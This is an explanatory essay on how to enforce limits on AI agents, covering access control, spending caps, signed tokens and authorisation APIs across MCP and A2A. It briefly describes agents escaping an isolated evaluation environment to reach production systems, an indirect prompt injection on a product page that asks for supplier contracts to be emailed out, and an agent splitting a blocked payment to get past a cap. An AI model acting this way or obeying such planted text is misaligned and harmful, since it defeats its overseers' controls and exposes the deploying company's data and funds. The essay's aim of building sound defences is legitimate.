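# Standard enforcement primitives for AI systems: access control, quotas, signed authorisations and revocation

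## AI agents, their tools and the points where an action can be blocked

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, such as a database query, a payment function or a mail client. An agent uses tools to produce effects, which are changes outside itself, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. People who deploy agents want to limit these effects, and computer security has long had small, general mechanisms for doing so. These include permission checks, counters that cap spending or the number of calls, signed documents that set out what their holder may do, and ways to cancel those documents before they expire. Each of these is an enforcement primitive, meaning a mechanism that makes an action possible or impossible, whatever rule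 it serves.

Within one company, the primitives work much as they did before agents existed. They are harder to enforce when an agent acts through tools, accounts and other agents that belong to different organisations, because one organisation's software often cannot interpret a limit set in another's. If every system gave a primitive the same meaning, any of them could apply a constraint that another had set. How far that is possible depends first on where an agent's action can be blocked and who controls each of those points.

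### One tool call, step by step

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a network connection or write to a disk. A second program, the host (some authors call it the harness), runs the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results.

A purchasing agent might need to reorder printer paper. The host has already fetched a list of available tools and placed it in the text that the model reads. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many agents use to reach tools, each entry in the list has a name, usually a description, and a schema that formally specifies the values the tool accepts. A tool for placing orders might be named "create_order" and take a seller, an item and an amount. The model reads the task and the list, then writes a request containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The host parses this text to extract the name and values,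 and packs them into a message. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the format of that message, including the method name "tools/call". The host sends the message to a tool server, which runs the tool's code and often contacts another service, such as the seller's order system or a bank. The server returns the result to the host, with a flag if something went wrong, and the host adds it to what the model reads next.

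A refusal returns by the same route. If the order breaks a business rule, the server returns an error that the model can read. Under the specification, the model is meant to correct itself and try again with other values. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but an agent whose 900-dollar order fails may try two orders of 450, so a block has to hold against a series of attempts.

Between the model's request and the effect there are five places where a component can stop the purchase.

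| Place | Who controls it | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The company that deploys the agent, or the vendor of the agent product | The tool name, the arguments, the conversation and earlier calls |
| Operating system | Whoever administers the machine | Which files, programs and connections a process opens, but not what an order means |
| Network gateway | Whoever runs the network that the traffic crosses | The destination, and as much of the request as the gateway can read |
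| Tool server | The server's operator, often another company | The tool name, the arguments and the caller's credentials |
| Receiving service | The bank, seller or other owner of the account or data | The final request and the account it concerns, often with no sign that an agent is behind it |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives the largest role to the host. Under its *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation, so that a server receives only the context it needs. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but the software on the host's side "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a person "should" always be able to deny a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host can conform without ever asking the user for confirmation.

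The version of MCP released in July 2026 puts the method and tool name in the headers of requests sent over HTTP, the web's standard protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A network gateway can use these headers to authorise or count calls without reading the message body. A server can also specify arguments to be copied into headers. The specification permits this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not for decimal numbers, so a gateway could read a price this way if it were given as 1999 cents but not as 19.99.

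No single enforcement point in the table is enough. The host has the most information about a purchase, but it is complicated software and so has bugs. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock that the network company Cloudflare published, therefore puts enforcement in both the host and the network, and aims for the two to fail independently. Network policy should still apply to a request that gets past a bug in the host, and a mistake in the network's settings should not open up a tool. The design leaves out the prompt because instructions shape a model's behaviour but don't block anything. Some systems also enforce rules at lower levels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes one that intercepts the requests a browser sends and another that confines the processes of MCP servers. Such systems cover routes that a check on tool calls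 may miss, but they are less precise, because somebody has to translate a rule about purchases into a rule about web requests or files.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to get at data they had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a component that intercepts every attempt by a program to use a resource and checks it against a list of what the user running the program may do. The report describes this list as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program they might use. Each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

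According to Anderson, the monitor must meet three requirements to be of any use. It must always be invoked, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny as the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

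Anderson gave an example of failure on a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Testers had already broken into the system several times.

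The requirements carry over to agents with little change. Suppose the host checks every call to "create_order" against a budget. If the agent also has a browser with the company's card saved in it, it can buy things without going through that check. If it can edit files on the machine where the host stores the budget, it can raise the budget. If the host uses a second language model to approve or reject calls, nobody can test the check completely.

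The requirement that the check always run is still called complete mediation, the name Saltzer and Schroeder gave it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). For an agent, it means that every path to an effect must pass through an enforcement point. This is harder to achieve than it was on one shared computer because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a single action by an agent may set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent identity, describes a case from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Agents with the legitimate task of solving a security benchmark found an unknown software flaw, escaped from their isolated environment, gained internet access and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check on the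 tools that a host offers does not cover a connection made in that way. Silverlock states that the guarantee of his own design holds only where execution and traffic cannot bypass mediation.

Anderson also deliberately left identifying users and securing the lines between them out of the reference monitor, which presupposes that both have been done. He was uneasy about networks because computers accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who gained control of one machine might compromise them all. He recommended further research.

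### Deciding and enforcing

A reference monitor decides whether the rules permit an action, then allows or blocks it. Modern systems often split these jobs between two components, a decision point and an enforcement point. The enforcement point sits in the path of the action. It holds each incoming call and sends the decision point a description of it (who is acting, what they want to do and to which resource). The decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer, which the enforcement point carries out. In Silverlock's design, an "access engine" makes the decision, and the host and the network enforce it.

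The split lets an administrator govern many enforcement points with one set of rules and change a rule in one place. If the decision point is unreachable, however, the enforcement point must either let the call through or fail closed, which means blocking the action when the check cannot be completed. Silverlock requires the shared control system to fail closed. An outage at the decision point will then stop a company's agents from working.

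### Signatures and tokens

Within one company, the enforcement point can usually look up who is calling. Between companies, it needs evidence that travels with the request, and the basic form is a digital signature. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which it shares. It uses the private key to compute a short value, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer deserves trust. AGNTCY, which issues signed "badges" to agents, likewise says that checking a badge establishes where it came from, and that whether to trust its issuer is a separate choice.

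A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to show what it may do. It is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability, an unforgeable ticket accepted as proof of its holder's right to the thing it names. A token typically identifies its issuer, the person or program it concerns, what it permits and when it expires. Some tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use them at once. Others are bound to a key, and the program presenting one must also prove that it has the key. In Silverlock's design, the host keeps that key and the model never receives it. Theft is enough of a concern that NIST (2026), the US standards agency, finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens. Even a well-protected token can carry only restrictions that its issuer wrote into it and that the receiver's software can read.

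### MCP and A2A

Two protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to their tools. By July 2026, its main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the project. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. A2A joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in August 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). More than 150 organisations support A2A.

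A2A standardises Agent Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. An Agent Card is a public file that describes an agent, its skills and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". Messages pass between the client and the remote agent, and an artifact is what the task produces. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory or plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the remote agent controls its own execution and may call several internal tools. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their systems to each other, but the company handing over the work cannot watch how it is done.

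Version 1.0 of A2A requires each agent to check authorisation on every operation, under its own rules. A task can pause to request authority that the agent lacks, but the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. AGNTCY also notes that an A2A request has no field for the operation the caller wants. The receiving agent infers the operation from free text, so a decision point between the two agents has no named action to evaluate.

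### Three companies and one limit

Company A runs a purchasing agent. Its finance department lets the agent spend up to 2,000 dollars a week, and only with sellers on an approved list. The purchasing agent uses A2A to delegate price comparison to an agent run by company B. It uses MCP to pay through a service run by company C.

The limit works inside A because the host keeps the approved list and a running total, and checks each payment request before it reaches the payment tool. By Thursday the total is 1,500 dollars. When the agent requests a further 600 dollars, the host blocks the payment because it would bring the week's total to 2,100 dollars, which is over the limit.

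The limit does not reach B in a form that software can enforce. A's agent can write "approved sellers only, 500 dollars left this week" in its message, and B's model may well follow this instruction, but B's enforcement points have no standard field for a budget or a list of sellers. B's agent may also pass part of the job to a tool or agent that A never sees, which receives the limit only if B's model copies it into the request.

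As long as B only returns prices, little can go wrong, since A's host can still reject an unapproved seller at payment. The risk is greater once B can commit money. Suppose good offers disappear within minutes, so A gives B's agent a token that C will accept for payments from A's account. On Friday B's agent uses it to pay 900 dollars to a seller that is not on A's list. C verifies the signature, confirms that the token has not expired and that the account has funds, and pays. Every component has worked as its owner designed it, but the week's spending is now 2,400 dollars while A's host still shows 1,500, because the payment never passed through it.

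Zhou and Zhang observe that a valid permission at one trust boundary does not establish permission at the next. The purchasing case shows that a restriction may not carry over either. A's limit applied only at A's host, but the power to spend passed to B and C.

A could ask C for a weekly cap on the account, and if C offers one, it would also bind B's agent. A and C would still have to agree whether a week starts on Monday or means the last seven days, and whether a payment counts when C accepts it or when the money arrives. The approved list would need a separate arrangement. If A changed its payment service or added a second one, its staff would have to settle all of this again.

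## How an enforcement primitive differs from a policy rule

If company C offers company A a weekly spending cap, C's payment software must be able to add up payments and refuse any that would take the total over the cap. These two functions form an enforcement primitive. They work the same way for any customer and any amount, so C needs to build them only once. Somebody at A must also supply the limit of 2,000 dollars, the account and the day on which the week begins. These details belong to a policy rule, which is a statement of who may do what, and under what conditions. The rule has no effect until a primitive enforces it. Companies could agree on how a cap counts payments, but A would still set its own limit.

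### Policy and mechanism in operating systems

Operating-system designers made this distinction around 1970 because most systems of the time supported only one way of running a computer, such as working through a queue of jobs, and customers who wanted another way often found the system hopeless to modify. *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (Brinch Hansen, 1970) described an alternative for the RC 4000, a Danish computer. The system had a small core, called the nucleus, with "no built-in strategy". The nucleus offered operations to create, start, stop and remove a running program, and to pass messages between programs. Other programs, which the customer could replace, decided what ran and when, using these operations. A supervising program could make two programs take turns in the same stretch of memory by stopping the first, copying it to disk, reading in the second and starting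 it, and the nucleus had no rule about how often to do this.

Hydra, an operating system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, took the idea further. In *HYDRA* (1974), Wulf, Cohen and colleagues argued that the separation leaves complex decisions to "the person who should make them". They classed protection as a mechanism and security as a policy. Hydra's kernel, the core of the system, checked whether a program held the right to use a file or other object. The security of the whole system depended on how people handed out those rights. In *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (1975), Cohen and Jefferson gave the example of taking back access to a file. The kernel had one operation that revoked access and another, freezing, that prevented revocation. Users could build their own arrangements from the two, because the kernel had no rule that a file's creator may revoke access.

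Hydra's designers did not regard the separation of policy from mechanism as complete. In *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*, Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975) described the kernel's mechanisms for scheduling, memory and protection. They wrote that the kernel consisted "(almost) entirely" of mechanisms, and that the policy left in it served only to settle competing requests for hardware fairly. Cohen and Jefferson went further and acknowledged that the choice of mechanisms has a "substantial impact" on the policies people can build. Hydra protected whole objects because its designers did not know how to control information directly. A user could therefore revoke access to a file, but the kernel had no operation for revoking access to everything that others had derived from it.

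Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp: An Experimental Computer System*, called the separation of policy from mechanism a compromise. The designers wanted ordinary programs to set the policies for processor time and memory. But such a program might contain bugs or be malicious, and switching to it for every decision would have been too slow. So they put a simple scheduler in the kernel, which ran the process with the highest priority and alternated between processes of equal priority. A separate program outside the kernel set each process's priority and the length of its turn. Wulf described such a mechanism as a "parametrized" policy.

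A spending cap is also a parametrized policy. Its form is fixed (add up the amounts and refuse anything that would take the total above a maximum), and its user sets the values. An expiry date on a token works the same way. In such mechanisms, the form is the primitive and the values are the rule, so two companies that want to share a cap have to agree on the form.

### Telling them apart

One test for telling a primitive from a policy rule is whether its meaning depends on the application. "Refuse the request if its signature does not match" means the same at a bank and at a hospital, so it describes a primitive. "Refuse unusual orders" is a policy rule, because what counts as unusual depends on the business.

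Rules and primitives also differ in who may change them. A's finance department can raise its limit without telling anyone, because the limit is a rule. If C changed how its cap counts refunds, every customer that relied on the cap would have to adapt. That is a change to the primitive, so C should announce it and give it a version number.

The test that causes the most trouble in practice is whether software can do the check without judging intent or meaning. Software can count calls, compare two numbers or verify a signature, but a person or a model has to estimate whether an email is misleading. That estimate is a judgement that supplies a fact to the rule, and is not itself a rule or a primitive.

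Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, built this separation into a design for approving high-risk actions. The rules list the evidence an action needs, and the system classifies each item as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. The action can go ahead only if every required item is valid. Wu and colleagues point out that this classification does not establish that the evidence is true. For example, an approval form can be complete and in date but still contain a false statement.

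### Five hard cases

Most limits that people want to place on agents mix the three parts.

| Limit | Rule | Primitive | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No more than 10 emails an hour" | The number, the period and the agent it covers | A counter and a block on sending | Almost none |
| "Do not share confidential data" | Which data, which recipients and which exceptions | A block on sending | Whether this message contains such data |
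| A harmful-content classifier | The score above which to block | A block on the message or tool call | The score |
| An instruction in a system prompt | The instruction | None | The model's interpretation of it |
| A legal duty of human oversight | Which actions need a person, and by when | A hold that only an authorised approval lifts | The person's decision |

The email limit comes closest to needing no judgement, but what counts as an email still depends on the application. One message to forty recipients could count as one email or forty. A calendar invitation might not count at all, although it makes the server send mail. A standard could define the counter and the hour, but the mail system would have to define an email.

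A rule about confidential data is difficult to enforce because it requires a judgement about what is confidential. Once a person has made that judgement and labelled a document, software can check the label. An agent, however, writes new text, and its summary of a labelled document has no label unless the host tracks where the data came from and adds one. Without such tracking, a person or a classifier has to assess each message. Hydra's designers left this problem of derived information unsolved.

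A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, usually with a score, and vendors often sell classifiers as guardrails. A score of 0.83 for "harmful" has no effect until a rule sets a threshold and an enforcement point blocks anything that scores above it. Thresholds are also hard to share, because if B and C both block above 0.8 but use different classifiers, they block different things. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents that use tools, calls any check that needs another language model call "structurally suspect". Such a check slows each step, and its results vary in the same way as the behaviour it is meant to limit. Designers will still need classifiers because some harms are detectable only from meaning. They can treat the score as fallible evidence and use firmer checks wherever a numeric limit, a list or a signature is enough.

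A system prompt is text that the deploying company places ahead of the user's conversation. "Never spend more than 500 dollars" in a system prompt is a rule with no enforcement primitive behind it. The model will usually comply, but if it does not, the payment tool will still accept a request for 900 dollars. Besanson ranks four places to put a constraint by how hard they are to get around. The prompt is the weakest, followed by code in the program that runs the agent, since the agent may find another path. A check inside the tool is stronger, and a control outside the agent's process, such as a network gateway, is the strongest. In his view, a legal requirement that exists only in the prompt is "an aspiration". He still thinks it is useful to tell the model about its limits, because the model can then plan more efficiently.

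Penalties during training leave a similar gap, which Besanson demonstrates with a small example. A system can take a safe action worth nothing or a risky one. The risky action earns a gain *G* most of the time, but with probability *ε* it breaks a hard constraint and incurs a penalty *M*. Its expected value is

(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM*,

which is positive whenever *ε* is less than *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 9,900, a system that maximises expected reward will take the risky action whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A block on the risky action works whatever the gain. Besanson claims only that such cases exist, and leaves open that a penalty may be adequate elsewhere.

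For human oversight, the primitive is an enforcement point that holds an action until an authorised person approves it. The policy rule has to include a deadline, because a fraudulent payment that someone could cancel within an hour may be unrecoverable the next day. Besanson's design blocks the action if nobody can answer in time. He calls escalation without a deadline "deferred autonomy".

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

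Even a perfect enforcement point with perfect facts cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the limits of what can be enforced by mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a step that would break the policy. These mechanisms have a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

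Schneider represents a run of the program, called an execution, as a sequence of steps *σ*. The monitor applies a test *p* that is true or false for a given execution. A policy is enforceable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The policy holds for a program exactly when *p*(*σ*) is true for every execution *σ* taken on its own.
2. If *p* is false for some finite beginning *τ*, it is false for every continuation of *τ*. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
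3. If *p*(*σ*) is false, it is already false for the first *i* steps of *σ*, for some finite *i*. Every violation happens at a definite point.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Ordinary access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. The limit of ten emails an hour is also one. The eleventh email in an hour violates it, and nothing the system does later can undo the violation.

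A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer." However long a customer has waited, an answer could still come, so the monitor can never declare a violation. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken payment. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

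Rules about the flow of information fail the first condition. Suppose a journalist asks a company's agent about a merger and the agent replies "no comment". Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have replied had there been no merger, and a record of one conversation does not contain that. No monitor of this type can therefore enforce "do not share confidential data" in its full sense. Designers replace it with a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". Schneider describes a two-state monitor for a rule like this. It starts in a state that permits everything, and the first file read moves it to a state that blocks sending.

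The stricter rule also blocks harmless messages, and in the extreme case a monitor could satisfy every safety property by letting nothing run. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. An agent with a mail tool, a browser and a shared calendar has at least three ways to send.

A rule can also be a safety property and still be unenforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's host can prevent outgoing tool calls, but it can only observe incoming messages and the passage of time. A duty to delete a customer's data within 30 days therefore needs a program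 that deletes the data.

Schneider's monitor can only halt a program. Researchers later modelled more powerful monitors as edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Suppose every payment must have an entry in the accounts, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The rule does not hold between the two steps, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to forbid the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself. Such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but they have practical limits. If the agent waits for the payment to succeed before it writes the entry, holding the payment leaves the agent stuck. And a monitor can insert only actions it can perform, so it cannot, for example, deliver a supplier's goods.

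Monitors that only block have an advantage when several companies are involved. Schneider points out that when they run together, they enforce all of their policies at once. If A's host enforces a budget and C's payment service enforces a list of sellers, a payment that passes through both must satisfy both, and neither company needs to understand the other's rule. Monitors that insert actions don't guarantee this, since one might insert an action that another forbids. This is a reason to start a shared standard with primitives that block.

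### Turning a rule into a check

To enforce a rule, somebody has to translate it into predicates, which are conditions that software can evaluate as true or false. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a list of predicates to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, meaning his son, but a new employee might also be called Bob. The rule's trigger is the event "Transfer", its check is "!is_to_family_member" (the exclamation mark means "not") and its response is "user_inspection". If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent pauses until the user confirms.

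The AgentSpec language can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model examine the situation and choose what to do next. AgentSpec counts the last option as enforcement, but it relies on the model's judgement, and nothing prevents the model from choosing the harmful action again.

How well a rule works depends mostly on its predicates. AgentSpec's "is_to_family_member" looks like a simple fact, but somebody must keep a list of the family's account numbers to check against. If the son opens a new account that is not on the list, the transfer rule asks for an unnecessary confirmation, which is a minor nuisance. An omission is more serious when a predicate lists dangerous actions instead of safe ones, because the rule then lets harm through. For example, "is_destructive_cmd" identifies dangerous computer commands such as "rm", which deletes files. If its author forgot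 a command that empties a file by overwriting it, the rule does not apply and the file is lost.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code. It also stopped every hazardous action by simulated household robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios, and the checks took milliseconds. The code tests covered 25 types of vulnerability, so the result is weak evidence about dangers for which nobody has written a rule. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's, write the rules. For the household robots, 95.56% of the actions that its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Its rules prevented traffic violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. AgentSpec enforced o1's rules just as mechanically, so the shortfall came from how o1 translated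 the requirements into rules.

SARC, Besanson's design, also specifies where each check should run. Each constraint has five fields: its source, its class, its predicate, how the system verifies it, and the response if it fails. For A's list of sellers, the source is the finance department, the predicate is "the seller is on the list", the check runs before the payment, and the response is to block the payment. The class is "hard", meaning no violation is acceptable. Soft constraints permit violations for a stated penalty, and escalation constraints hand control to a person.

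SARC then assigns each constraint to one or more of four enforcement sites:

- The pre-action gate runs before the host sends a tool call. Hard constraints such as the seller list belong here.
- The action-time monitor runs alongside the call and can interrupt it, for instance when a data service's charges mount up during a long query.
- The post-action auditor compares the situation before and after. It cannot undo an overspend, but it can block or slow the next purchase.
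- The escalation router sends a flagged action to a person and returns the answer.

Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. With exact predicates, no purchase violated a hard constraint. When he made the predicates or the enforcement unreliable, violations rose with those errors rather than with the number of opportunities to break a rule. Overspending against a soft limit was 89.5% lower than in a baseline that evaluated rules as code without SARC's responses. Besanson attributes this to one response, slowing the agent after an overspend, and claims no inherent advantage for SARC. The simulation tests the mechanism under controlled conditions and cannot measure how often real predicates are wrong.

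Vague obligations lose the most meaning when they are translated into enforceable rules. Suppose a company must ensure that a competent person effectively oversees its agent's purchases. An engineer might implement this as a predicate that blocks any order above 500 dollars until the log contains an approval from someone on a list. The predicate treats being on the list as a proxy for competence and doesn't test whether the oversight is effective. A manager who approves 300 orders in a row without reading them satisfies it. It also allows six orders of 499 dollars without review, and could delay an urgent, harmless order for 600 dollars all weekend.

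Records of the checks do not recover the meaning lost when an engineer translates a duty into a predicate. Besanson wrote a program that compares an agent's log with its specification to confirm that every applicable constraint ran in the right place and triggered the declared response. But if the predicate misses a class of harmful actions, he writes, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification". An auditor of the purchasing company would therefore need to examine both the log and how the engineer interpreted the duty.

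### Can a mechanism be neutral?

A critic could object that the distinction between primitive and rule hides a choice, because every mechanism makes some policies easier than others. Early operating systems support this objection. Brinch Hansen's nucleus supposedly contained no policies, but it had at least two, both sensible. It shared computing time in equal turns among all active programs, whatever their place in the hierarchy. It also limited how many messages a program could have outstanding, so that no single program could use up the shared message storage.

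Agent protocols contain similar choices. The Model Context Protocol bans copying decimal numbers into request headers, which favours price limits in whole cents. A2A has no field for the operation a caller wants, which favours rules about who is calling over rules about what they request. Defaults have the same effect. The vendor's default becomes the company's rule if an administrator never chooses what happens when the decision point is unreachable.

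Hydra's designers had largely conceded this point, but their practice suggests a reply. A mechanism can be useful to people with different policies without being perfectly neutral. Its usefulness depends on how many policies it rules out, and designers can reduce that number. Wulf and colleagues considered file ownership a useful idea but left it out of the kernel, because building it in at the lowest level would have excluded other kinds of secure system. They provided both revocation and freezing for the same reason, so that people who disagreed about revocation could each have what they wanted. A standard for agents could likewise set no default for an unreachable decision point and require each company to state its choice.

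The reply is weaker between companies than within one computer. C will not let A run arbitrary policy code in its payment system, for much the same safety and speed reasons that led Hydra's designers to put a scheduler in the kernel. A can set only the parameters that C offers. If a standard has a field for money but none for the purposes a recipient may use data for, budgets will carry over from one company to the next but privacy limits will not. Optional extra fields would only partly help, because an enforcement point without code for a field must either ignore it, which drops the limit, or refuse the request, which blocks legitimate work.

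## Access control: deciding on an action before it happens

Before an action happens, access control determines whether a principal may perform an operation on a resource. A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf a request is made. When company A's purchasing agent asks company C's service to pay a seller, the principal is A, the operation is a payment and the resource is A's account. There are two classic ways for C to store the permissions.

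### Access lists and capabilities

Access lists and capabilities both derive from Anderson's table of users and resources. An access list is the column for one resource, kept with that resource. With an access list, C would keep a list of everyone who may pay from A's account and check each caller against it. A capability is a single cell of the table, which the user holds as an unforgeable ticket, and C checks the ticket instead of the caller's name.

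With a list, C can easily see who has access and remove them. But C must establish who is calling, and A's agent can't bring in a helper until somebody adds the helper to the list. A capability avoids both steps, because A's agent can pass it straight to B's agent, but then nobody has a complete record of who holds a copy. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) credits capability systems with the idea that authority is something one can hold, narrow and pass on, but adds that narrowing a capability is harder than passing it on. Between companies, a capability usually takes the form of a signed token.

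Large organisations usually give permissions to a role, such as "purchaser", and assign people to it rather than listing them one by one. Wei and Xiong point out that this relies on software behaving as the role's author expected, whereas an agent works out for itself what a purchaser does. A list is also useless if the service never checks who is calling. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 reachable MCP servers, about 41% of which exposed tools without authentication.

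### The confused deputy

An access check can give the wrong result even when the service identifies the caller correctly. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example. A company that sold computer time let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

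The customer had no permission to access the billing file. The compiler did, but only for the company's purposes. It was a deputy with two sources of authority, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Capabilities prevent this mistake because the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, and had no capability for the billing file.

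An agent that holds a company's credentials is also a deputy. An attacker can misuse its authority by planting instructions in material it will read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose A's purchasing agent reads a product page that contains a hidden instruction to email A's supplier contracts to a certain address "to receive the trade price". If the model follows the instruction, the mail server sends the contracts, because the request comes from an agent that is allowed to send mail.

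Hardy's customer could mislead the compiler only through a file name. An agent reads web pages, emails and tool results in the same stream of text as its instructions, and any of them can redirect it. Wei and Xiong therefore regard prompt injection as a failure of authorisation more than a weakness of the model. In their example, an agent that obeys the words "also copy Bob" in a document is treating data as authority. Delegation adds more deputies, and limiting each one does not limit the task as a whole. Two agents that are each allowed one purchase can buy the same item twice.

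Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. The compiler's author could write code that always used the customer's ticket for the customer's file, but in an agent the model chooses which ticket goes with which request, and a planted sentence can influence that choice. It still helps to withhold tickets the agent doesn't need. An agent that only compares prices doesn't need to send mail, and if it has no ticket for mail, the instruction on the product page can't make it email the contracts.

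### One order as an authorisation request

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a format that enforcement points can use to query decision points about permissions, however a company stores them. This lets a company combine an enforcement point from one supplier with a decision point from another. The specification was developed by AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, and became final in January 2026.

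A request has up to four parts. The subject is the user or program that wants to act, and has a type and an identifier. The action has a name. The resource, like the subject, has a type and an identifier. An optional context describes the circumstances, such as the time of day. The first three can also carry extra properties. On Thursday, when A's agent has spent 1,500 of its 2,000 dollars and tries to order 600 dollars' worth of paper, A's host could hold the call and send this to its decision point:

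```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent-1" },
  "action":   { "name": "create_order",
                "properties": { "amount_cents": 60000 } },
  "resource": { "type": "seller", "id": "paper-supplier-17" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-12-03T14:05-05:00",
                "spent_this_week_cents": 150000 }
}
```

The decision point could reply:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "weekly limit exceeded",
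               "remaining_cents": 50000 }
}
```

Only the "decision" field is required, and its value is either true or false. If it is false, the enforcement point must block the action. The reason and the remaining amount are in an optional context object, whose format the specification leaves to implementers. They can also use this object for obligations, such as a duty to log the order. However, if the decision is true and the enforcement point cannot interpret the context, the specification allows it to reject the request but does not require it to. An enforcement point can therefore conform to the specification and still let an order through unlogged when the decision point approved it on condition that it be logged.

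Gazitt and colleagues left the policy language out of scope. This does little harm, because the 2,000-dollar limit never appears in the exchange and A can write its rule in any language. They also left out how a decision point manages state, which causes more trouble. In the example, the decision point relies on the host's figure for the week's spending. If B's agent has made payments that didn't pass through A's host, that figure is too low and the answer may be wrong. The decision point could keep the total itself, but the API has no message for reporting that an approved order later failed.

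A similar problem arises when an enforcement point sends several requests in one message, because the decision point treats them as independent. If 500 dollars are left in the budget, it could approve three orders of 400 dollars because each one fits on its own.

A chose most of the names in the example. The specification fixes the word "resource" but leaves open whether the resource in a purchase is the seller, the account or the goods. If C's decision point expects an account there, and an amount in dollars, it could read A's request without error and still not find the values it needs. Inside one company, a single team can choose the names, which avoids this problem.

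### Two specifications called ACS

AuthZEN's API covers how to ask for a decision, but not when in an agent's work to ask. Two specifications from 2026, both abbreviated ACS, cover this. The Agent Control Standard grew out of work at Zenity, a security company, and appeared on 27 May. It now belongs to OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification followed six days later, as Futurum's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes.

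Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight interception points at which the host pauses for a verdict: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output is sent, and when the agent shuts down. At each point, the host supplies a snapshot of the available information, and the engine arranges it into an input that has the same layout whatever framework the agent uses. This input includes the item under examination (for a tool call, its arguments), details of the tool, and annotations from classifiers or other models, so the policy receives their fallible judgements as labelled evidence. The policy is usually written in Rego, an existing language for such rules.

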